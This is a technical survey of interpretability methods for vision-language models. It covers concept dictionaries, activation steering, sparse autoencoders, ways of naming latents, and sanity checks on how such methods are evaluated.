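The factorisation produces concept vectors without labels, so Parekh and colleagues interpret each one by looking at the five photographs with the highest scores for the concept and by decoding the vector into words. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, the last step of the language model, turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A concept vector $u_k$ has the same length as an activation, so $W_U u_k$ also gives a score for every token. They take the 15 highest-scoring tokens and keep the English words of three or more letters, except common ones such as "the".

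For "dog", one vector represented hot dogs, and others represented black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running or playing, and dogs together with cats. For one test photograph, the vectors for long hair, small dogs and black-and-white coats all had high scores, a combination that K-means could not have expressed.

A name is more credible when both the photographs and the words support it, as when the photographs show black dogs and the words include "black". But five photographs can still give a wrong impression. Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 test photographs by hand and, for four concepts, selected those with more than half of the concept's maximum score. The name fitted all the photographs selected for "hot dog", 93% of those for "black dog", 76% for "brown or orange dog" and 50% for "bulldog". The bulldog vector also responded to toy dogs, some of which were among its top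 photographs. The brown vector sometimes responded to dark-coloured dogs, which was not apparent from its top photographs or words. These percentages don't show how many bulldogs or brown dogs the vectors missed.

### How well the words fit new photographs

Parekh and colleagues ran their main experiments on DePALM, a captioner that joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model OPT-6.7B. Only the connector between them had been trained on captions. They took activations from layer 31, the last before the unembedding matrix. For each test photograph, they found the concept with the highest score and measured how well its words fitted the photograph. They used CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the photograph and the words.

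They compared the dictionaries with random words and with a baseline that does no factoring. The baseline uses the longest activation vectors in $Z$ as its concept vectors and assigns each new photograph to the nearest one. The human captions show how high CLIPScore goes for a good description. The table also gives the overlap, the average share of a concept's words that belong to another concept in the dictionary. The columns for 30 words are averages over further nouns from COCO.

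| Words from | CLIPScore: dog | CLIPScore: bus | CLIPScore: 30 words | Overlap: dog | Overlap: bus | Overlap: 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | – | – | – |
| Simple baseline | 0.546 | 0.667 | 0.626 | 0.371 | 0.622 | 0.443 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.634 | 0.631 | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.156 |
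| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.736 | 0.763 | – | – | – |

For "dog", Semi-NMF had the highest CLIPScore of the four methods, but its score was only about a third of the way from the score for random words to the score for human captions. Parekh and colleagues tested the differences between methods for eight words. Compared with the simple baseline, which does no factoring, Semi-NMF scored significantly higher on "dog" and "cat" and significantly lower on "bus". Compared with K-means, it scored significantly higher on "cat" and significantly lower on "cake", with no significant difference on the other six. So Semi-NMF does not consistently find better-fitting words than either method.

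The advantage of Semi-NMF is that its concepts differ from each other, with two concepts sharing only about 9% of their words. With K-means, each vector is an average of activations taken when the model was about to write "dog", so many of the vectors produce "dog" and similar words. These words fit almost any photograph of a dog, which also benefits the simple baseline. Low overlap isn't enough on its own, because sets of unrelated words hardly overlap either. PCA's concepts had almost no overlap, but for "bus" their words fitted the photographs about as badly as random words.

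A captioner that contains CLIP's own image encoder might have an unfair advantage on CLIPScore, so Parekh and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of DePALM with other encoders, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The scores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602, nearly the same as with CLIP. Results on LLaVA were also similar, including the simple baseline's win on "bus".

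### Why the words appear only in late layers

Parekh and colleagues built a dictionary at every layer for "dog" and "cat". In the early layers, the decoded words matched the top photographs no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably at around layers 20 to 25 of 32. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model connects pictures with words only at that depth.

In CoX-LMM, the top photographs of each concept already belonged together in earlier layers, so the vectors did represent something there. If the words decoded from those layers make little sense, the decoding method may be the reason. The model uses the unembedding matrix only after the last layer, and applying it earlier, a technique known as the logit lens, gives only an approximation. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, points out that information the model relies on later may not appear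 among the top tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) instead compares visual tokens with the activations of words inside whole phrases. In one randomly chosen example from layer 0, this produced phrases such as "blue tail of plane with white swirls", while the logit lens gave "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". The comparison shows that the decoding method can matter a lot, although it concerns visual tokens, whereas CoX-LMM mostly uses the position where the model writes the word.

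The other reason is that image and text activations mix at different layers in different models. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, sorted the activations of image and text tokens into 8,192 neighbourhoods per layer and counted the mixed ones, in which neither image nor text tokens made up 80% or more. LLaVA-1.5 had none at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29, which fits late mixing. Qwen3-VL had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27, probably because it feeds image features into several of its early layers. An analyst who looked only at late layers of Qwen3-VL could miss much of the mixing.

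### A high score is not a reason for the word

CoX-LMM explains a photograph by listing its highest-scoring concepts. Parekh and colleagues state that this list describes the model's representation but does not explain its output, and that explaining the output would also require measuring each concept's importance.

At the last layer, some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let $w$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for "dog". If we ignore a normalisation step, the model's score for "dog" is $w \cdot z$. Replacing $z$ with its approximation gives

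$$w \cdot z \approx \sum_k v_k \,(w \cdot u_k)$$

so a concept contributes its presence score $v_k$ times the amount by which its vector promotes "dog". Suppose "long hair" has a presence score of 3 and promotes "dog" by 0.1, while "puppy" has a presence score of 1 and promotes it by 2. Their contributions are 0.3 and 2. A ranking by presence would put "long hair" first, although "puppy" contributes almost seven times as much. In earlier layers the calculation is harder, because the remaining layers also process the activation before it reaches the unembedding matrix.

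CLIPScore measures how well a concept's words fit the photograph, not whether the concept influenced the caption. It is also a similarity score based on CLIP, so it shares CLIP's weaknesses.

### How fine-tuning moves the concepts

Dictionaries can also show how further training changes a model. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same group, compares LLaVA before and after fine-tuning on three sets of image descriptions: 21,000 that mention colours, 27,000 that mention places and 5,000 that mention sentiments. It passes the same photographs through the original and the fine-tuned model and builds a dictionary of 20 concepts for each, this time with K-means.

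After the captioning model was trained on places, its concepts for "person" decoded to more words for places. Some concepts kept most of their words and became slightly more specialised, while others changed completely. In a similar experiment on a smaller captioner, two "dog" concepts that represented hot dogs moved less than most of the others.

To describe these changes, Khayatan and colleagues compute a shift vector for each original concept. Let $a_m$ be the original model's activation for photograph $m$, $b_m$ the fine-tuned model's activation, and $A_k$ the set of photographs in cluster $k$. The shift vector is the average change over the cluster, and adding it to the original concept gives the shifted concept:

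$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m), \qquad u_k^{\text{shifted}} = u_k + \alpha\,\Delta_k$$

With the default $\alpha = 1$, most shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned model's concepts than the original concepts did. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that simple shifts can recover much of what fine-tuning does to the concepts. The match was better for concepts whose photographs had all shifted in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.65 after training on colours, 0.58 after places and 0.45 after sentiments.

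The result is less striking than it sounds. In K-means, $u_k$ is the average of $a_m$ over the cluster, so for $\alpha = 1$ the original activations cancel:

$$u_k + \Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} b_m$$

The shifted concept is the fine-tuned model's average activation for the same photographs, which explains why Khayatan and colleagues found that no other value of $\alpha$ they tried did much better than 1. If the shifted concept is close to one of the fine-tuned model's own concepts, the photographs that the original model grouped together have largely stayed together. This doesn't show that one could have found the new concepts without fine-tuning, since the shift vectors come from the fine-tuned model's activations.

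### Steering answers with shift vectors

Khayatan and colleagues also used differences between activations to change a model's answers, which doesn't require a dictionary. To turn "yes" into "no", they used a few hundred examples to subtract the mean activation for "yes" answers from the mean for "no" answers, then added the difference to the activations for new questions. They tested this on about 5,000 questions about photographs, steering LLaVA at its last layer. The table shows how often the model gave each answer compared with no steering, and its accuracy on three types of question.

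| Steering | Original answer | Target answer | Accuracy: yes/no | Accuracy: numbers | Accuracy: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.8% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Yes to no | −828 | +828 | 69.0% | 56.8% | 69.0% |
| 1 to 3 | −215 | +144 | 90.7% | 54.5% | 71.1% |
| White to black | −98 | +441 | 90.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

The first vector had the intended effect, with little effect on the other types of question. The third was much less precise. The number of "black" answers rose by 441 but the number of "white" answers fell by only 98, so at least 343 of the new "black" answers replaced answers other than "white". Side effects were larger in another model, Qwen2-VL. When Khayatan and colleagues steered it from "yes" to "no", its accuracy on the "other" questions fell from 75% to 41%, and the number of yes-or-no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034.

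Steering at the last layer also reveals little about how the model uses the image. Apart from the effect of the normalisation step, adding a vector there changes each word's score by an amount that does not depend on the image. A vector that promotes "no" would therefore do so even if the model made no use of the image.

The experiments that do use the dictionary steer the model with the difference between two K-means concepts. From the many such pairs, Khayatan and colleagues selected those with the strongest effect on particular answers. In a smaller test, one vector changed 181 "yes" answers to "no" and changed accuracy on other types of question by less than one percentage point. Another produced 162 more "red" answers but lowered accuracy on the "other" questions by 38 points. Some differences between concepts can therefore change a particular answer with little effect on other types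 of question, but a typical pair probably works less well because the tested pairs were selected for their strong effects.

The dictionary had a clearer advantage in making captions gender-neutral. Of 794 LLaVA captions with words such as "man" or "girl", 232 became neutral with a single difference of means, and 632 did when Khayatan and colleagues instead moved each gendered concept towards the most similar neutral one. One caption changed from "a man in a red jacket" to "a skier", which simply replacing "man" with "person" would not have produced. The gap was smaller for Qwen2-VL (134 against 300 of 926 captions) and Idefics2 (237 against 315 of 815).

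They also tried to make Qwen2-VL refuse harmful requests, again using a vector computed from average activations rather than taken from a dictionary. The model refused more often when the harmful content was in the text than when it was in the picture. They therefore subtracted the average activation for unsafe answers to harmful pictures from the average for refusals of written requests with a blank image. Steering with this vector cut the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 45 to 5 out of 100. The steered model still answered 97 of 100 questions about how to prevent such activities. But the two averaged groups differ in whether the model saw a harmful picture as well as in whether it refused, so the vector may partly represent the absence of a harmful picture. The scoring looked only for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count a harmful answer as a refusal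 if it contained one.

This kind of steering also applies the same vector to every request. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Steer* that this is too crude, because a model should refuse to help with a crime, while a medical question may call for advice to see a doctor. They train a small network to predict a different steering vector for each input, and report that this reduces both harmful answers and false descriptions of pictures more than a fixed vector does.

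## Concepts found by sparse autoencoders, and how they are named

A CoX-LMM dictionary has 20 concepts and covers the photographs for a single word. To find concepts across all kinds of pictures, researchers now often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns thousands of directions at once. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $c$ with one score per direction, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

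$$c = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Each entry of the code belongs to one latent, whose concept vector is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1$$

The SAE training objective is nearly the same as the Semi-NMF objective. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) writes matrix factorisation and SAEs as one problem with different constraints. The practical difference is that Semi-NMF solves a new minimisation for every photograph, while a trained SAE encoder gets the scores from one matrix multiplication. The sparsity penalty in the SAE objective shrinks every score. Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop this penalty and instead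 keep the $K$ highest scores and set the rest to zero.

Most SAEs have many more latents than an activation has numbers, because of the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose activations have two numbers, and three concepts have vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the dot products of the activation with the three vectors are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so an encoder that uses these vectors recovers the code $(2, 0, 0)$ exactly. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so both scores are half their true value. The code has to be sparse because the scheme works only if few concepts are present at once.

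How much an overlap matters therefore depends on the data. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between latents $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j]$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the concept vectors and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all activations. If the vectors for "grass" and "keyboard" overlap, little harm follows, because the two rarely appear in the same picture. The same overlap between "grass" and "zebra" would distort many scores. In SAEs trained on a small language model and on handwritten digits, Costa and Tolooshams found that tightly constrained designs mainly reduce the overlap between latents that are active together. They did not study vision-language models, but the argument applies to any SAE: the angles between its vectors are not enough to tell how far its scores interfere.

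### Whether a latent responds to one thing

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder, using photographs from ImageNet. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, and they measure this by comparing the photographs that activate it. Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of photographs $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and let $a_n$ be the latent's score on photograph $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both photographs activate the latent:

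$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent that responds to few photographs could never score near 1, yet some of the reported latents do.

In every layer tested, the best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01. The best latent in an SAE with only as many latents as CLIP had units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00. A top score among so many latents is weak evidence, since two nearly identical photographs are enough to produce it. The stronger evidence is that about 90% of the latents in the smaller SAE scored higher than CLIP's own units. Allowing fewer active latents per photograph raised the scores further but made the reconstruction worse. The SAE explained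 75% of the variance in the activations with 50 active latents, 67% with 20 and 31% with one.

Pach and colleagues also showed people the top 16 photographs of two latents and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

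The score and the question asked of participants are both about how similar whole photographs look, which is not quite the same as whether they share one concept. For example, a latent for stripes that responds to zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings would score poorly. A latent that responds only to photographs of zebras would score well whether it represents the stripes, the animal or the grass.

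To test how latents affect generated text, Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after LLaVA's vision encoder and fixed one latent at a chosen value for every visual token. When they gave the model a white image, asked for a love poem and raised a "pencil" latent, it wrote about pencils. In a larger test, they had LLaVA describe an image in one word while they set one latent at a time to 100, then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the photographs that most activated the latent. Steering raised this similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 for a white image and from 0.211 to 0.263 for ImageNet photographs. Correct pairs of photograph and class name averaged 0.283 and random pairs 0.185, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered score and the average for correct pairs.

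In one experiment, Lanza and colleagues forced latents to nearly 20 times their average activation. Activations this high show what a vector can make the model write, but not how much the latent contributes to an ordinary caption.

### Latents shared by images and text

An SAE on the vision encoder never processes words. Inside the language model, however, image and text tokens pass through the same residual stream, so a single latent of an SAE placed there can respond to both. Lanza and colleagues looked for such latents among the first 5,000 of an existing SAE at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA.

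For each latent, one study picked the five samples whose image patches activated it most and the five whose words activated it most. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, proposed one name for the images and one for the texts. Its input included the images with the inactive patches blacked out, along with each image's question and answer. The latent counted as multimodal if two dual encoders, CLIP and ALIGN, both gave the two names a similarity above 0.8.

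This procedure produced 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal latents, which leaves about 2,100 without a usable name. The number of multimodal latents depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 249 latents with both a visual and a textual name, 223 would pass a cutoff of 0.7 and 23 would pass a cutoff of 0.9.

Lanza and colleagues also tested whether the dual encoders could use each latent's images to pick out its name from all the names. A match counted as a success if that name ranked in the top $n$, and they averaged the success rate over $n$ from 1 to 5. With CLIP, the average was 66%, compared with 25% for an earlier method that named latents without the questions and answers. With ALIGN, it was 67%, compared with 22%. The earlier method had named 1,391 visual latents, so each of its names probably had to outrank more alternatives, which would account for part of the gain. The two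 methods scored almost the same on a coarser test of whether each name belonged to the right category, such as texture or colour.

Another weakness of SAEs on images is that the active patches often don't form a sensible region, which becomes visible when the inactive patches are blacked out. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to both a park bench and patches of grass. An ordinary SAE treats each patch separately, so nothing in its training encourages neighbouring patches of one object to share a latent. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the monosemanticity score was 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text.

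Their structured SAE first groups patches that are close together and attend to each other strongly. It then adds two penalties to the training objective, both computed from a table of scores $c_{ij}$ with one column $j$ for each latent:

$$L_{\text{group}} = \sum_j \sqrt{\sum_i c_{ij}^2}, \qquad L_{\text{exclusive}} = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i |c_{ij}|\Big)^2$$

The group penalty applies within a region. If two patches activate the same latent, each with a score of 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, but if they activate different latents, it is 2. Training therefore favours a single latent that covers the whole region. The exclusive penalty applies between regions. One latent that is active in two regions gives a penalty of $(1+1)^2 = 4$, while two latents with one region each give $1 + 1 = 2$, so different regions tend to get different latents.

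For each region that shows a concept, Liao and colleagues found the latent whose active patches fitted it best. The overlap between patches and region (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) rose from 0.52 to 0.59 at layer 15. Some increase was to be expected, because the penalties train latents to fill regions. Neither penalty applies to text tokens, but the share of latents with matching image and text names still rose by 4.3% at layer 5. Liao and colleagues suggest that a shared latent becomes easier to describe in both modalities once its image patches stop mixing objects with backgrounds.

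In CLIP, where image and text embeddings lie in separate parts of the space, SAEs often learn latents that respond only to images or only to text. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, 2026) added a small term to the training objective that rewards similar codes for a photograph and its caption. On artificial data with known concepts, where shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, latents matched the true concepts with an accuracy of 0.52, up from 0.29 without the term. When the directions differed, accuracy stayed at 0.82, so the term did not seem to create false shared concepts. In six dual encoders, removing the latents that responded to only one modality closed the gap between image and text embeddings without harming performance. This suggests that dual encoders have shared concepts, which an ordinary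 SAE can split into an image latent and a text latent.

### Names from the images that activate a latent

An SAE returns numbered latents, which someone still has to name. Parekh and colleagues could decode a concept vector into words because it came from the last layer of a language model, but a vision encoder has no vocabulary to decode into, so its latents can't be named this way.

One way to name a latent is to use CLIP to find the word on a list that is most similar to the latent's top photographs. This is quick, but the right word may not be on the list, and words that fit the same photographs get similar scores. The other common method, which Lanza and colleagues use, is to show the top photographs to a multimodal model and ask what they have in common, and the answer can be any phrase.

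Both methods fail when attributes occur together, as with the zebras in dry grass. Even if the latent represents the grass, a model used to find a common theme will probably output "zebras", because people describing such photographs usually mention the animal. The explainer would need images containing only one of the two to distinguish between them.

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, test such open-ended names by using them to predict which images activate a latent. They take up to 100 images that activate the latent and 100 that don't, none of which were used to find the name. They give GPT-4.1 only the name and have it decide whether the name applies to each image. They score its answers with F1, which combines the share of the images it picked that activate the latent with the share of the activating images that it picked. Guessing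 would give an F1 of about 50%.

The test was checked on artificial faces with known attributes, such as glasses. The true names scored 88% and automatically generated ones 85%. Even the true names fell short of 100% because the concept vectors are imperfect. SAE latents, which have no true names, typically scored between 60% and 71%, and it is hard to tell whether the names or the latents cause the lower scores. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the research group EleutherAI makes the same objection to tests of this kind and proposes measuring how interpretable a latent is without generating a name.

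The test can be used to compare ways of choosing the images. For microscope images of tissue, the most strongly activating images gave worse names (64%) than images drawn at random from the upper 60% of activations (70%). For satellite photographs, the figures were 65% and 71%, with the random images drawn from the upper 50%. The most strongly activating images are often unusual. For example, a latent that represented pale staining of tissue activated most strongly on empty slides. Strongly activating images worked well for the artificial faces, few of which are unusual.

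Meissen and colleagues also varied the contrast images, which show the explainer what the latent does not respond to. One option was to generate pairs of images that differed only in the concept. The table gives the F1 scores with GPT-4.1. The score for similar real images is from the better of two search methods.

| Contrast images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
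| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real images | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs are in principle the right way to separate attributes that occur together. They worked for faces, where a generator can remove a hat without changing anything else. They did badly on tissue and satellite images, where a concept like "open water" fills the whole picture and it isn't clear what the same picture would look like without it.

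A good F1 score also doesn't rule out the zebra mistake. Random images without dry grass rarely contain zebras, so if most test images with dry grass also contain zebras, the name "zebras" will predict the dry-grass latent's activations well. The test can expose the wrong name only if some test images show dry grass without zebras or zebras without dry grass.

### Steering a latent on an empty image

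In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) name latents without using top images. They give a multimodal model a white image, add one latent's concept vector to the activations at every position in the vision encoder, and ask the model what it sees. Because the image is blank, nothing else appears in it alongside the concept. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

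They applied this to SAEs with 8,192 latents in the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and compared it with two versions of the top-image method. One version hides the patches that don't activate the latent, and the other shows the full image with a heat map. They also tried combining the approaches by giving the model the top images while adding the vector to the images' activations. To test a name, they used an image generator to make pictures of it and measured how often such a picture activated the latent more than a random ImageNet photograph did, with 0.5 being chance.

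| How the name was found | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, other patches hidden | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heat map | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Combination, other patches hidden | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Combination with heat map | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave the worst names, and the combination gave the best. CLIP similarity between names and top images varied little across the five methods, from 0.186 to 0.193 for Gemma 3, which is a reason not to rely on it for judging names.

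One possible reason steering is weak is that an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. The encoder determines which images activate a latent, while steering adds the decoder's vector. These need not represent exactly the same thing, much as a classifier direction can differ from the difference of means. The steered model's description of a white image may therefore be accurate for the vector but fail to predict when the latent is active.

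Ferrando and colleagues argue that steering nevertheless avoids the bias from attributes that occur together. They took the 300 latents for which the names from steering and from top images differed most in how well they fitted the active patches. For InternVL3, the heat-map method gave animal names to 125 latents that steering had described as background, such as "thin, intertwining branches". The combined method did so for 117, so it keeps most of the bias.

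These figures exaggerate the advantage of steering. The count includes only latents that steering described as background, so steering could not make such errors, and the 300 latents were extreme cases. Hiding the other patches in the top images reduced the number of errors from 125 to 19. Most of the bias in this sample therefore came from showing the explainer the rest of the picture, and hiding it is a simpler remedy than steering. For Gemma 3, though, hiding the patches also made the names worse at predicting activations, probably because a patch is often hard to recognise without its context.

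Steering may be most useful as a check on names based on top images. When the steered name and the top-image name were similar in meaning, the top-image name did better in the test with generated pictures. Names from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so the method may benefit from newer models.

### Labels borrowed from a language model

Researchers have already trained large SAEs on several language models and published automatic labels for their latents. VISTA, by Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, makes these labels usable for images. It trains the connector of a LLaVA-style model so that an SAE trained only on text can reconstruct the visual tokens. The training objective is the usual loss for predicting text plus the reconstruction error

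$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \big\| \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \big\|^2$$

where $e^l$ is a visual token's activation at layer $l$ and $M$ is the set of layers to which the constraint applies. The language model, the vision encoder and the SAEs stay frozen. If a patch shows a dog, the hope is that it will activate the latent already labelled "dog".

Kravets and colleagues measured success by taking the three most active latents at each layer and asking a language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. For Gemma-2-2B with the image encoder DINOv2, the constraint tripled this matching rate on average. Without it, visual tokens came to resemble text only in Gemma's last layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B they never did. This standard is lenient because only one of the three labels has to match, and a broad label fits many images.

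They therefore also checked where in the image a latent was active. With DINOv2, the most active token lay inside the matching object 93% of the time. With CLIP, it did so only 20% of the time, so a "cat" latent could be most active on a patch of background. CLIP's training uses only the embedding of the whole image, so it does little to keep information about an object at the object's position. The gap narrowed with larger language models but did not close.

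In another experiment, they subtracted an object's vector from the patches that showed it, or added the vector for a different object. A language model graded each new description, giving 2 points if it changed as intended and otherwise stayed accurate, 1 point if it changed but included invented details, and 0 if the change failed. Over 100 images, VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, while the best methods that steered the vision encoder reached 1.06 and 0.99. When they trained the connector without the constraint, the averages dropped to 0.22 and 0.06. So the labels correspond to what the language model that receives these tokens uses from them, at least for common objects. After a removal, that model often described something plausible in the object's place, such as a person sitting on a couch where the cat had been.

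VISTA alters the model it explains by training the connector to produce tokens that fit the text SAE, so the labels may not apply to an existing model such as LLaVA, whose connector had no such training. Any visual property without a matching text latent gets a broader label or none. The training slightly reduced performance for the smallest model but improved it on most benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B.

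### Scores that random baselines can reach

The measures used to judge SAEs give conflicting results. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted a naming test from language models to images. A model captions each cell of a grid laid over a photograph. A language model then names a latent from the captions and the latent's activations, and uses that name to predict the activations for cells of other photographs. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, and a user study supported this score as a measure of interpretability.

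They computed it for SAEs trained on three image encoders and three collections of photographs. It did not correlate with reconstruction error, sparsity, the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues or several measures of the dictionary's geometry, and these did not correlate with one another either. Captions of small cells lose a lot of visual detail, which could hide a real relationship. But an analyst who picks the SAE with the highest monosemanticity score cannot assume that its latents will be the easiest to name.

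A more basic worry is that an SAE could score well without having found anything about the model. The evidence comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. An automatic naming test rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The later conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reported this result "in many settings" across a range of model sizes.

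A random network still gives similar inputs similar activations, so an SAE can pick up patterns in the data that the network never learned to use. The same could happen with images, since green patches would get similar activations even in an untrained encoder. According to a comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, on the forum LessWrong, several interpretability researchers said the result was valid but partly due to the automatic naming procedure.

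In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised the SAE. In their strongest baseline, each concept vector started with random values and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These SAEs scored close to normal ones on naming (0.87 against 0.90), on recognising concepts from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

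However, the baseline is much less random than it seems. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to an entirely different, learned direction, whereas two random vectors in the studied model, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully frozen vectors, some results were clearly worse: one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on editing instead of 0.73. Only concept recognition stayed level, at 0.70, probably because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 latents by chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against that measure than against the others.

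Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known concepts, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the BatchTopK type that Pach and colleagues use, recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them common ones. The TopK type, which Lanza and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues use, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a rare concept, such as surgical ink in medical photographs, has its own latent.

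Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend their baselines as a routine check. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of tests for language-model SAEs and concluded that two of the tests should not be used.

Some work on images already includes such checks. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their steering with random vectors of the same length and with the vectors of other randomly chosen latents, and the names were much worse on every measure. This shows that the names depend on the particular vector, but not that an SAE on an untrained encoder would do worse. Rocchi and colleagues propose testing whether a few SAE vectors, added together with positive weights, can reproduce concept vectors learned from human-labelled images. An SAE that fails on concepts the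 network is known to encode is suspect, however well it reconstructs the activations. The test doesn't cover the thousands of latents without labels.

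## Scoring concepts by image-text similarity

A dual encoder can score a concept from its name alone, so the analyst needs no example images, no trained dictionary and no method for naming latents. The analyst embeds a photograph and a list of concept names, computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each name, and lists the names with the highest values. If $u(x)$ is the embedding of photograph $x$ and $t_c$ is the embedding of the name of concept $c$, the similarity score is

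$$s_c(x) = \cos(u(x), t_c)$$

Parekh and colleagues evaluated CoX-LMM with a rescaled version of this score, and LG-CAV uses it as a training label. The score takes very little compute because the concept names need to be embedded only once.

Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) reports average CLIP similarities between 0.16 and 0.19 for photographs and the names of parts visible in them, such as wings or arches, far below the maximum of 1. Some names also score higher than others on almost any photograph. *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, Yun et al., 2024) therefore standardises the scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If "stripes" has a mean of 0.15 over many photographs and a standard deviation of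 0.02, a score of 0.20 is high, at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

### From a list of scores to a classifier

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier whose final step uses only concept scores. That step is usually a weighted sum:

$$f_y(x) = b_y + \sum_c w_{y,c}\, s_c(x)$$

Here $w_{y,c}$ is the weight of concept $c$ for class $y$, $b_y$ is a constant, and the model predicts the class with the highest $f_y$. The original bottleneck models learned to score concepts from images that people had labelled for every concept. CLIP's similarity scores can replace those labels.

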